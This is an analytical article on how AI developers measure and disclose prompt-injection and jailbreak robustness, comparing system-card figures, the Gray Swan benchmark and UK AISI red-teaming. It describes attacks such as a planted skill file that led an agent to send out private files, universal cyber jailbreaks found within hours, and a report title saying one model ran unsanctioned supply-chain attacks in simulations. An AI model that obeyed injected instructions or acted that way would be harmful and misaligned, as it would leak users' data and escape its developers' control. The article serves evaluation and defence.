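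Another correction came from Gray Swan, which found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had in fact used thinking, because a default setting had changed and the test software didn't set the option explicitly. On the graphical desktop, the July card gives Opus 5 an attack success rate of 0.39% without thinking. In September the figure was 3.57%, about nine times as high, although fallbacks may account for part of the rise. Readers of the July card would have concluded that turning off thinking made no difference. For Opus 4.8, which the error did not affect, thinking lowered the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%.

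### Repeated attempts

Anthropic's tables count both attempts and scenarios. If *k* attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the predicted share of scenarios broken is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table compares that prediction with the testers' results. The first four rows cover models without injection safeguards. Gray Swan tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as released to the public.

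| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% |
| Opus 5, coding, older attacker, July | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |

The reported figure is lower every time because success rates differ between scenarios. If scenario *i* has success rate *p*ᵢ, the expected share of scenarios broken in *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*. That curve flattens as *p*ᵢ rises, since a scenario can be broken only once, so its average over unequal scenarios is always below its value at the average rate. Attackers who learn from failures push the figure up, but in these tests the differences between scenarios clearly had a larger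 effect.

For example, attacks on Opus 5 in the browser succeeded in an average of 3.70% of 1,290 attempts, or about 48 times. All 48 successes were in 11 environments, where attacks worked about 43% of the time, and none were in the other 118. Someone whose daily work resembles one of those 11 environments has a serious problem that the average hides, while most other users face less risk than the average implies.

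Which count matters more depends on the attacker. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, where the success rate per attempt determines the number of victims. At the rates for Opus 5 and the stronger Shade, the probes would cut the number of hijacked agents from about 910 to about 180. The number of scenarios broken matters more when an attacker wants one particular company's source code and can keep trying. Shade eventually succeeded in all 40 scenarios with or without the probes, but it needed more attempts with them, which would give a defender more chances to notice.

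Scenario counts are also often tiny. VentureBeat reported figures of 78.6% and 57.1% for Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop. These match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later desktop tests use 14 scenarios. If the earlier test did too, the figures are much less precise than they look. If the scenarios were a random sample, 11 out of 14 would be compatible with any true rate from about 49% to 95%, and 8 out of 14 with any from about 29% to 82%.

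With so few scenarios, a safeguard can appear to make a model easier to attack. In the July card, Shade broke 7 of 14 desktop scenarios against Opus 4.8 without probes and 8 with them. Against Mythos 5 in coding, it broke 8 of 40 without probes and 11 with them. Chance is the most likely explanation, because the share of successful attempts fell in both cases and a single success in 200 attempts is enough to count a scenario as broken.

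### What zero out of 129 rules out

The risk can be above zero even when a test records no successful attacks. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high it could be. If each of *n* scenarios has a true chance *p* of a successful attack, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. Any true rate above 3/*n* would have produced at least one successful attack more than 95% of the time.

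The upper limit is about 2.3% for 129 scenarios and about 2.7% for the 110 in the September card. The true rate could be far lower. But at a rate of 2.3%, if an agent faced one attack of this kind each day, always in a new environment, attackers would have about an even chance of hijacking it within 30 days.

It is safer to use the number of environments than the number of attempts. Using attempts gives 3/1,290, or 0.23%, which would be valid if the ten attempts in each environment were independent, but the uneven results without safeguards show that they are not.

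The same arithmetic limits comparisons between protected models. With auto mode on, attackers broke one scenario against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. One break in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, so the difference is no evidence that the newer model is safer in that configuration. The results without safeguards are evidence of improvement, because the number of broken environments fell from 81 to 11, a drop much too large to be luck.

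The rule also requires the test scenarios to be a random sample of what an agent will face. Anthropic's are not, so the estimated risk could be too high or too low. It may be too high because Anthropic chose high-quality attacks and made sure the model always encountered them, whereas most hostile text on the web is probably cruder and many agents will never open the page that contains it. It may be too low because attackers can also use routes that the test leaves out.

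Within days of Cowork's launch in early 2026, researchers at PromptArmor planted a file in a folder the agent could read, disguised as a document that teaches the agent a new skill. Hidden instructions in the file led Claude to send private files through Anthropic's API address, which the agent's sandbox allowed. VentureBeat reported that the attack worked on two models, including Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable at the time. Users could not have learned about this risk from tests on web pages, however good the results.

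### OpenAI's score against known attacks

OpenAI reports the share of attacks that its models resist, so higher is better. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection only in a short paragraph and one row of four numbers. The numbers cover connectors, which link the model to outside services. For the test, OpenAI placed attacks it already knew about in the output of a tool.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. This means the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about eighteen times as many. The drop in score looks small because most recent scores are close to 1. OpenAI printed both scores side by side but didn't comment on the decline. Anthropic had a similar setback when Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding, and VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's card reported this explicitly.

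Less than three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1.000 on the connectors test.

| Model | Connectors, April card | Connectors, July card | Search and function-calling, July card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1.000 | 0.910 |
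| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.999 | 0.897 |

OpenAI's explanation is a general note that it uses recent versions of older models for comparison, and that their values "may vary slightly" from those it published before. But GPT-5.5's fall from 37 successful attacks in a thousand to practically none is more than a slight change, and the other three older models kept exactly the same scores. OpenAI may have improved GPT-5.5 after release, but a reader can't tell whether it changed the model, the grading or something else about the test.

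There is little sign that OpenAI was trying to make its record look better. Other GPT-5.5 scores also changed between the two cards, and some got worse. For example, its score on a test of long conversations about mental health fell from 0.981 to 0.820. Still, someone who chose GPT-5.5 in April can't use the July card to learn how the model they chose performed.

OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks the test includes, but if each trial is scored as a pass or a fail, Luna's 0.999 requires at least 667 trials. With fewer, even one failure would round the score to 0.998 or less. By the rule of three, no failures in 667 independent trials would put the true failure rate below about 0.45%, so the sample is probably large enough. The test's weakness is that its attacks are old, which makes it the kind of static test that made the twelve published defences look stronger than they were.

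The July card adds a harder and more informative test, which uses stronger versions of the attacks aimed at web search and function-calling, where the model operates external software. GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910, so the share of successful attacks fell from about 30% to 9%. That is real progress, and OpenAI deserves some credit for adding a test that its flagship still fails some of the time. But it left the GPT-5.5 entry blank, so readers can't tell whether the new model improved on the one it replaced.

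OpenAI gives no results for repeated attempts and doesn't specify whether the products' other defences were running during the injection tests. Its 0.963 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 31.5%, which looks much worse, because the two tests differed in almost every condition that could affect the results.

### Google's adjective and Meta's guardrails

In its card for Gemini 3, Google calls it "our most secure model yet", with "increased resistance to prompt injections". VentureBeat found that Google reported improvements over earlier models but no absolute attack success rate. "Increased resistance" would be true whether the success rate had fallen from 90% to 80% or from 5% to 0.5%. Google also publishes a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, but the red-teaming in it is organised by dangerous capabilities, and VentureBeat found that prompt injection was not among them.

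Google does measure the risk. The agent-swarm study by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind included success rates against Gemini 4 Argon, with a named attacker and a budget, which is more than most system cards offer. A customer who read only the Gemini 3 card would not know that Google could produce such numbers.

Meta's main figure is for LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails that developers can put around a model. It combines PromptGuard 2, a classifier that checks for injected instructions, with AlignmentCheck, which audits what the agent is doing. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office tasks, the two together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat.

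A tenfold reduction is useful if it holds up. Unlike Anthropic's browser test, this is an experiment anyone can repeat, because the benchmark and the guardrails are both public. But it uses AgentDojo's standard attacks, and low scores on those haven't held up well against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search beat both Meta-SecAlign and a PromptGuard filter in more than 90% of scenarios. Neither result tests LlamaFirewall's combination of guardrails, and AlignmentCheck might stop some attacks that a classifier misses. Still, the 1.75% is best read as a score against attacks that were already public, like OpenAI's score on connectors.

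Customers also can't learn much about Meta's own assistant from the LlamaFirewall figure. The rate will differ for a company that installs LlamaFirewall around a different model with different tools and permissions, and for a person who uses a Meta product with its own defences.

### Gray Swan's comparison across developers

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is the closest thing to a common scale. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack leading models, then collects the attacks that work on several models and replays them against new ones. It built the benchmark with two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and with AI developers including Anthropic. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and graphical desktops, and the attackers try to cause irreversible harm, such as by stealing private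 data or making payments.

The July version used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic published these results for an attacker with 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
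| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

OpenAI and Gray Swan published tests of GPT-5.6 within about two weeks of each other. Sol resisted every known attack on connectors in OpenAI's test. In Gray Swan's, a single attack succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. The tests also ranked OpenAI's models differently. OpenAI found the cheaper Terra more robust than Sol on search and function-calling, but attackers broke Terra about 1.5 times as often as Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark.

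By September the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reported that 1.0% of attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 when allowed 15 attempts. The best result from another developer was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and attackers' success rates against most other models were between 24% and 53%. Yet VentureBeat had found no injection rate in Google's Gemini 3 card. Leaving out such figures keeps customers uninformed, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model is weak.

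Readers have several reasons to be careful with a ranking that one competitor publishes and wins. Gray Swan is a business that supplies the Shade attacker for Anthropic's other tests and needs developers' cooperation to run its competitions. A company that has worked with Gray Swan over many releases has also had more chances to learn how its attackers think. Anthropic says it never trained on its browser environments, but it doesn't say the same in its account of Gray Swan's benchmark.

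Some features of the test work against Claude. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without Anthropic's injection safeguards, but it reached rival models through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards. Models that contestants had attacked directly tend to do worse, because many of the attacks were designed for them. Anthropic warned in July that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not comparable for this reason, and in September it left such models out. Gray Swan's stronger Shade also produced the 91% against Opus 5, which suggests that Gray Swan was not going easy on Anthropic. The gap between Claude and the other models is so wide that I doubt these biases explain all of it, though an evaluator with no commercial stake could better settle the question.

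The order of these figures is more reliable than their sizes. Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% for a single attempt rests on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, and two or three more would have changed it noticeably. Success also varied by setting. With 15 attempts, attackers got through in 4.1% of cases on graphical desktops, 0.3% in coding and none in tool use.

A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful over time. Developers see the attacks or similar ones, newer models resist them, and after a few releases everyone's score is close to perfect. This happened to Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic stopped reporting in mid-2026 because its models were at or near the top score. Gray Swan tries to prevent this by continuing to run competitions and add attacks. Opus 5's 15-attempt attack success rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. The September test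 included more attacks and had fallbacks switched on. The newer attacks are the likelier cause of the rise, because fallbacks did not seem to weaken Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 on this benchmark.

Anthropic reported the old benchmark at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and it reports the new one at 1, 10 and 15. The new scenarios are harder and more realistic, and Anthropic argues, plausibly, that they separate models better at low attempt counts. But the comparison across developers no longer covers attackers who try 100 times.

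The recent cards also no longer include results from live attackers. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran a one-week bounty in which outsiders attacked the new model directly. According to a footnote in the Opus 5 card, the equivalent bounty was still being set up, and the prompt-injection section of the September card contains no bounty results. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the next versions, so even the September figures now describe an older model.

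## OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 under British government testing

Some of the best evidence about jailbreaks of OpenAI's models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within Britain's technology department that has tested leading models since late 2023. In 2026 its experts attacked the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI summarised their findings in its system cards, alongside its own results, which were much more reassuring.

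### Six hours on GPT-5.5

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious cyber requests that the safeguards were supposed to block. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce prohibited content for every request, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. The jailbreak took six hours to develop.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem. AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

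OpenAI next writes in the card that the launch configuration blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". Those campaigns were run by other external red teams, which OpenAI doesn't name, so the sentence doesn't cover AISI's jailbreak. A hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the whole system was secure, when no outsider had confirmed a fix for the most serious attack in the section.

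AISI also published this finding, alongside its tests of the model's hacking ability, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. Readers therefore did not depend on OpenAI alone for it.

### OpenAI's own evidence for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 has far more detail. The company added a layer of defence to its flagship model, Sol, and to the cheaper Terra. Activation classifiers check the model's internal computations for warning signs while it writes, and can pause the answer until a separate check decides whether it is harmful. OpenAI also kept the system it already used for GPT-5.5 as a further layer. In that system, a fast classifier picks out exchanges about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model, the safety reasoner, reads those and blocks the dangerous ones.

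OpenAI attacked this stack with automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The searches used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak from these searches on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps.

| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no jailbreak | 83.6% |
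| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, early safeguards | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

Some jailbreaks degrade a model's answers so badly that they are useless, but the top two rows show that this one barely reduced Sol's ability. The fall from 83.0% to 10.0% is therefore due to blocking.

OpenAI also measured recall, the share of dangerous cases that its monitoring system flags. On a deliberately hard test set, recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, so the system missed about one cyber case in five. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless cases the system flagged by mistake. Recall is hard to judge without that figure, since a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

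In the cyber results, checking prompts alone caught 74.9% of cases and checking the model's output alone caught 79.8%. OpenAI reports an "overall" figure of 80.6% but doesn't define the term. If it means that at least one check caught the case, the prompt check added less than one percentage point, because it missed nearly all the cases that the output check missed. If the two checks had missed cases independently, together they would have missed 0.251 × 0.202, or about 5%, for a recall of 95%.

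Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but does not say how many there were.

AISI tested in several rounds, and OpenAI fixed the problems AISI reported between rounds. In every round AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

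### Fixing a jailbreak and fixing its class

The 0% and AISI's results are compatible because they are about different attacks. OpenAI's search returned the best jailbreak it found. OpenAI changed the safeguards until that jailbreak failed, then ran it again and reported 0% "for this attack". It would have got the same figure even if other attacks still worked.

The 10.0% figure is more informative, although it looks worse. OpenAI measured it before tuning the safeguards against that jailbreak, so it gives some idea of how they handle a new attack. The safeguards stopped about seven in eight of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. That would be a respectable result if the automated search were as good as a human expert at finding jailbreaks, but AISI's record suggests that it wasn't. OpenAI published no CyberGym score for AISI's jailbreaks with the safeguards running, which would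 have been the best evidence of the gap between AISI and the automated search.

OpenAI can easily block a reported jailbreak by training a classifier on it or rewording the policy that the safety reasoner applies. But the underlying weakness may remain, and someone who knows the old attack could then look for a variant that works. Removing the whole class of attack means that the variants fail too, including those nobody has written yet.

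Rerunning the reported attack can't show whether a fix blocks only that attack or its whole class. Testing systematic variations of the attack helps more, and letting the person who found it try again helps most. AISI's repeated rounds were this last kind of test. If OpenAI's fixes had removed whole classes of attack, AISI should have needed longer each time or found nothing. OpenAI doesn't give times for the separate rounds, so AISI may have been slowing down. But it found something every time, and its forecast of "similar" jailbreaks suggests that its experts thought the underlying weakness was still there.

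In cybersecurity, a safeguard strict enough to stop every version of a malicious request will also block an unusual amount of legitimate work, because defenders often have to do what an attacker would do to find out whether a flaw is real. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, suggests that misuse with few harmless counterparts may be easier to defend against, and AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology.

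OpenAI sorts users instead of requests. Security professionals can apply for trusted access, and everyone else gets a model that refuses much more. In the later card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that when defenders asked for a working demonstration of a flaw, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of the tasks under standard access and 90% under Daybreak Blue, the trusted tier. Astra completed 2.4% and 92%. Standard access therefore blocks most of this help for anyone who asks directly, but these figures don't measure what happens when someone uses a jailbreak.

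### What grey-box access gave the testers

AISI attacked GPT-5.6 with more access than an ordinary customer has. OpenAI gave AISI's experts the exact wording of the safeguard policies, the safety reasoner's written reasoning about each exchange, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. The private teams got the reasoning and the verdicts through a special connection that otherwise mirrored the product. OpenAI called this level of access unprecedented.

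A customer whose request fails sees only a refusal or an answer that breaks off. The main model may have declined, or one of several classifiers may have blocked the request, and the customer can't tell which or why. A tester with grey-box access can see both, and so learns from each failed attempt. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 possible settings, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, 30 tries are enough. The comparison is inexact, but layered safeguards also get much of their protection from the attacker not knowing which layer has failed, and grey-box access removes that protection.

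This is clearly the better way to test for flaws. OpenAI learns of more weaknesses per hour of an expert's time and gets an explanation of each. It also learns that a layer is weak even when another layer stops the attacks that get through it. OpenAI's own red team had similar privileges when it attacked Astra.

The results probably overstate what ordinary attackers can do. The "within hours" figure comes from skilled, invited testers who had information that OpenAI keeps from the public and presumably didn't risk having their accounts banned. Someone without those advantages might need weeks, or might give up.

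OpenAI can take only limited comfort from this. AISI has a small team and a deadline, whereas a popular product faces many attackers for as long as it is on sale, and only one of them has to succeed. Someone who copies a universal jailbreak from a forum needs neither the skill nor the inside information that went into making it. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak therefore protects the public only until somebody publishes one. After that, how quickly OpenAI fixes it matters more. OpenAI describes a rapid-response team for this purpose, but in its accounts of the team it gives no typical time from report to fix.

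### Two kinds of hours

The 700,000 GPU-hours in the cards measure the defender's effort and, like any count of red-teaming hours, indicate little about the result. AISI's six hours are the effort an attacker needed to succeed, which is much closer to the exploitability readers care about.

| Model | Tester | Disclosed effort | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours to a universal jailbreak | Worked on every malicious cyber request supplied; fix unverified |
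| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | Best attack fell from 10.0% to 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private teams | More than a month | All findings mitigated; number not given |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated search | About 200,000 GPU-hours, partial count | New jailbreaks found and mitigated |
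| GPT-6 Astra | Four private teams | Not given | No jailbreak met the criteria |

Compute isn't even a reliable measure of effort, and outsiders can't tell from the two figures in the table whether OpenAI tested Astra or GPT-5.6 harder. Astra's figure is less than a third of GPT-5.6's, but it covers only one measured portion of the work and leaves out the compute used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attackers get more out of each hour.

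Expert time is a better measure, and AISI has used it to track progress. Its trends report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that its experts attacked with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long by AISI's estimate, and required a new jailbreak. AISI broke both, as it had every other system it had tested, so a list of which models it had broken would not have shown the improvement.

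*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's announcement of the report, spoke of "huge strides", but two tests are weak support for that. Suppose that an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work, so that the time to a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the later system's test would last at least 42 times as long as the earlier one's in about one in 43 pairs of tests. The later system was therefore very probably harder to break, but a 95% interval for the true ratio runs from just above 1 to about 1,600, so "40 times" is a rough guess at how much harder. AISI doesn't name the systems, and says that progress has been much more limited for some developers and outside biology.

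The time also depends on who is testing and what they can see. AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours and often broke GPT-5.6's "within hours". The safeguards may still have improved a good deal between the two models, because AISI could draw on its earlier work on GPT-5.5 and OpenAI says it gave greater access for GPT-5.6 than before. A fair comparison would need the same access, the same definition of success and experts of similar skill. FAR.AI, another outside tester, has since compared the cost of breaking four developers' models, including GPT-5.6.

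In data from a public attack contest, AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building, testing and deploying them. A large effort is a reason to expect stronger safeguards, but readers still need to see how well those safeguards performed.

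### Disclosure without a veto

OpenAI deserves credit for printing AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 within a page or two of its own 0% figure, because they make that figure look much less impressive. A company that only wanted to look secure could have reported just the work of the four private teams, which ended with everything mitigated. By the likelihood test, the paragraph on AISI's findings is some of the strongest evidence in the card, because OpenAI could hardly have written it if the safeguards had held. OpenAI deserves a little less credit for GPT-5.5, since AISI was publishing that finding itself.

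Critics can answer that the findings changed nothing important. AISI broke the safeguards in every round and told OpenAI to expect further breaks, and the model still went on general sale. OpenAI's account of the tests doesn't name any result that would delay a launch. The company accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding one. It doesn't put a number on "considerable", so it could say it had met that aim whatever the testers reported.

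OpenAI argues that a jailbreak is only the start of an attack. Severe harm takes a series of successful steps, and the company says it has placed barriers throughout to stop attackers who complete one step. Before the general release, it conceded that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse", a passage quoted in the commentary *GPT-5.6 The System Card*. OpenAI also monitors accounts across conversations. Those that cross a risk threshold get automated and sometimes human review, after which OpenAI may watch them more closely, block more of their requests, or suspend or ban them. Firms that resell the model can label their end users, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

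OpenAI also judged the stakes to be limited. In its tests, Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't on their own carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI argued that while this remained true, defenders would gain more than attackers from wide access. If so, releasing a model with breakable safeguards could be sensible despite AISI's jailbreaks.

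The argument about capability is stronger than the one about the chain. Barriers in series multiply an attacker's difficulties only if they fail independently, and the recall figures suggest that at least two of them fail together. Some of AISI's jailbreaks also kept working through long agentic tasks, so a single attack got past the safeguards repeatedly. The remaining barrier is account enforcement, which may well stop most real criminals, but OpenAI gives no figures for it, such as how much an attacker gets done before losing an account or how quickly banned users return. OpenAI could measure this by giving a red team ordinary accounts and enforcing bans as usual. It does say that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. However, a stricter threshold would produce more blocks even if the extra ones fell on legitimate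 work, and OpenAI warns legitimate users to expect some friction.

So "the test did not bind" is too sweeping for GPT-5.6. AISI's findings forced changes to the product, although the card doesn't show that they changed the launch. The criticism fits GPT-5.5 better. OpenAI knew about a universal jailbreak and believed it had fixed it. AISI was willing to check the fix, but its attempt had failed for a technical reason. The answer seems worth much more than the effort of supplying a working configuration and waiting for AISI to try again, although OpenAI doesn't say how long that would have taken.

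### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, which shows that security concerns can delay a launch at the company. It also began working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which could eventually make terms like "high-severity" comparable between system cards.

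OpenAI's testing of Astra partly addressed whether its safeguards block a whole class of jailbreaks or only a single one. OpenAI reran the cyber jailbreaks that people had reported for earlier models, then tried systematic variations on established attacks, which is a real improvement on rerunning a single attack. Neither the reruns nor the variations produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development. Searches for new techniques did find further jailbreaks that yielded help with exploits, and OpenAI mitigated those, so it can claim at most to have closed some known families of jailbreaks.

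Astra itself also refuses more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the cyber prompts in OpenAI's static jailbreak test, with the other safeguards turned off, Astra resisted 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0%, though the choice of prompts puts older models at a disadvantage.

Four private teams with grey-box access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is better evidence than the GPU-hours, especially if the same teams had found flaws in GPT-5.6, but OpenAI doesn't name them or say how long they spent. To count, a jailbreak had to both unlock forbidden behaviour and preserve the model's skill at the task. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI referred to "all findings", apparently a broader category, so the change from some findings to none may overstate the improvement.

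For biology, OpenAI included test results from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The requests came from a benchmark, so these results don't measure how well the safeguards withstand an expert trying to bypass them.

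The safeguards section includes no results from AISI, although AISI broke the cyber safeguards of the previous two models and Astra is more dangerous than either. AISI had access to Astra before release, and its work appears in the card's sections on alignment and on how easily people can monitor the model. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports AISI's pre-release testing, but the testers had turned off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them. OpenAI doesn't explain why the section has no AISI results. AISI may have tested the safeguards without either side publishing the results, or it may have spent its time on other questions.

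Jailbreak resistance doesn't always improve with each version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had worsened and adjusted the point at which both new models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, thought the adjustment only partly made up for the decline, but credited OpenAI with stating the decline plainly.

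AISI's latest results for OpenAI's models show what the safeguards have to prevent. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and in which nobody had planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model broke through in all 12 runs. AISI ran the test with the cyber safeguards disabled, and cautions that the results don't reflect how the model performs with them on.

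## Claude Fable 5 and the jailbreak that led to export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers meant to stop the public from using its hacking abilities. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone until 1 July. Both sides agreed that the jailbreak worked but disagreed about how much it helped an attacker. The industry had no standard way to measure that at the time.

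Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners who defend important software. A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's products, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead.

### What the launch tests covered

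In its launch post, Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". According to the system card, this figure comes from a public contest in which participants made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic had added safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic believes these attempts took something like 1,000 hours. The only contest on Fable 5 itself was private and drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

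The public contest's figures work out to an average of 36 seconds per attempt. At that pace, the private contest would have taken about 20 hours, though its participants may well have spent longer on each attempt. Still, a reader of the launch post would naturally assume that Fable 5 had withstood all 1,000 hours.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained without refusals. It had up to 400 turns to steer a target model through a short hacking task, and could rewind the conversation after being blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Some accounts give the last two figures as 56.6% and 5.4%, which are consistent with the card, but its text gives only whole numbers.

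This comparison is good evidence that the new safeguards made attacks harder. The attacker was the same each time, and Anthropic chose tasks that its weaker models could usually complete, so failures were more likely due to the safeguards than to a lack of skill. However, the attacker was an older and weaker model than its target, and the tasks were mostly simple. The card also reports that human experts did better.

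| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours | A jailbreak that got answers to single hacking questions |
| AISI | Same | About two more days | Some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser; no universal jailbreak |
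| 10a Labs | Similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single question answered |

The first and last rows cover the same safeguards and the same kind of request. Thirty public jailbreaks never worked, while AISI's experts wrote a new one that worked within hours. The twelve research defences showed the same gap between static and adaptive attacks.

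AISI warned that its times do not measure how robust the safeguards are and cannot be compared with its tests of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks in a short testing window. Mowshowitz still saw progress, writing in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that earlier systems' safeguards had failed completely within hours. Progress is plausible, but given AISI's warning, the times do not prove it.

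Anthropic set a testable target for its classifiers, which it expected to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". OpenAI promised only that a universal jailbreak would take "considerable" effort. AISI's results suggest that Fable 5 fell short of Anthropic's target for single questions and came closer to it for long tasks.

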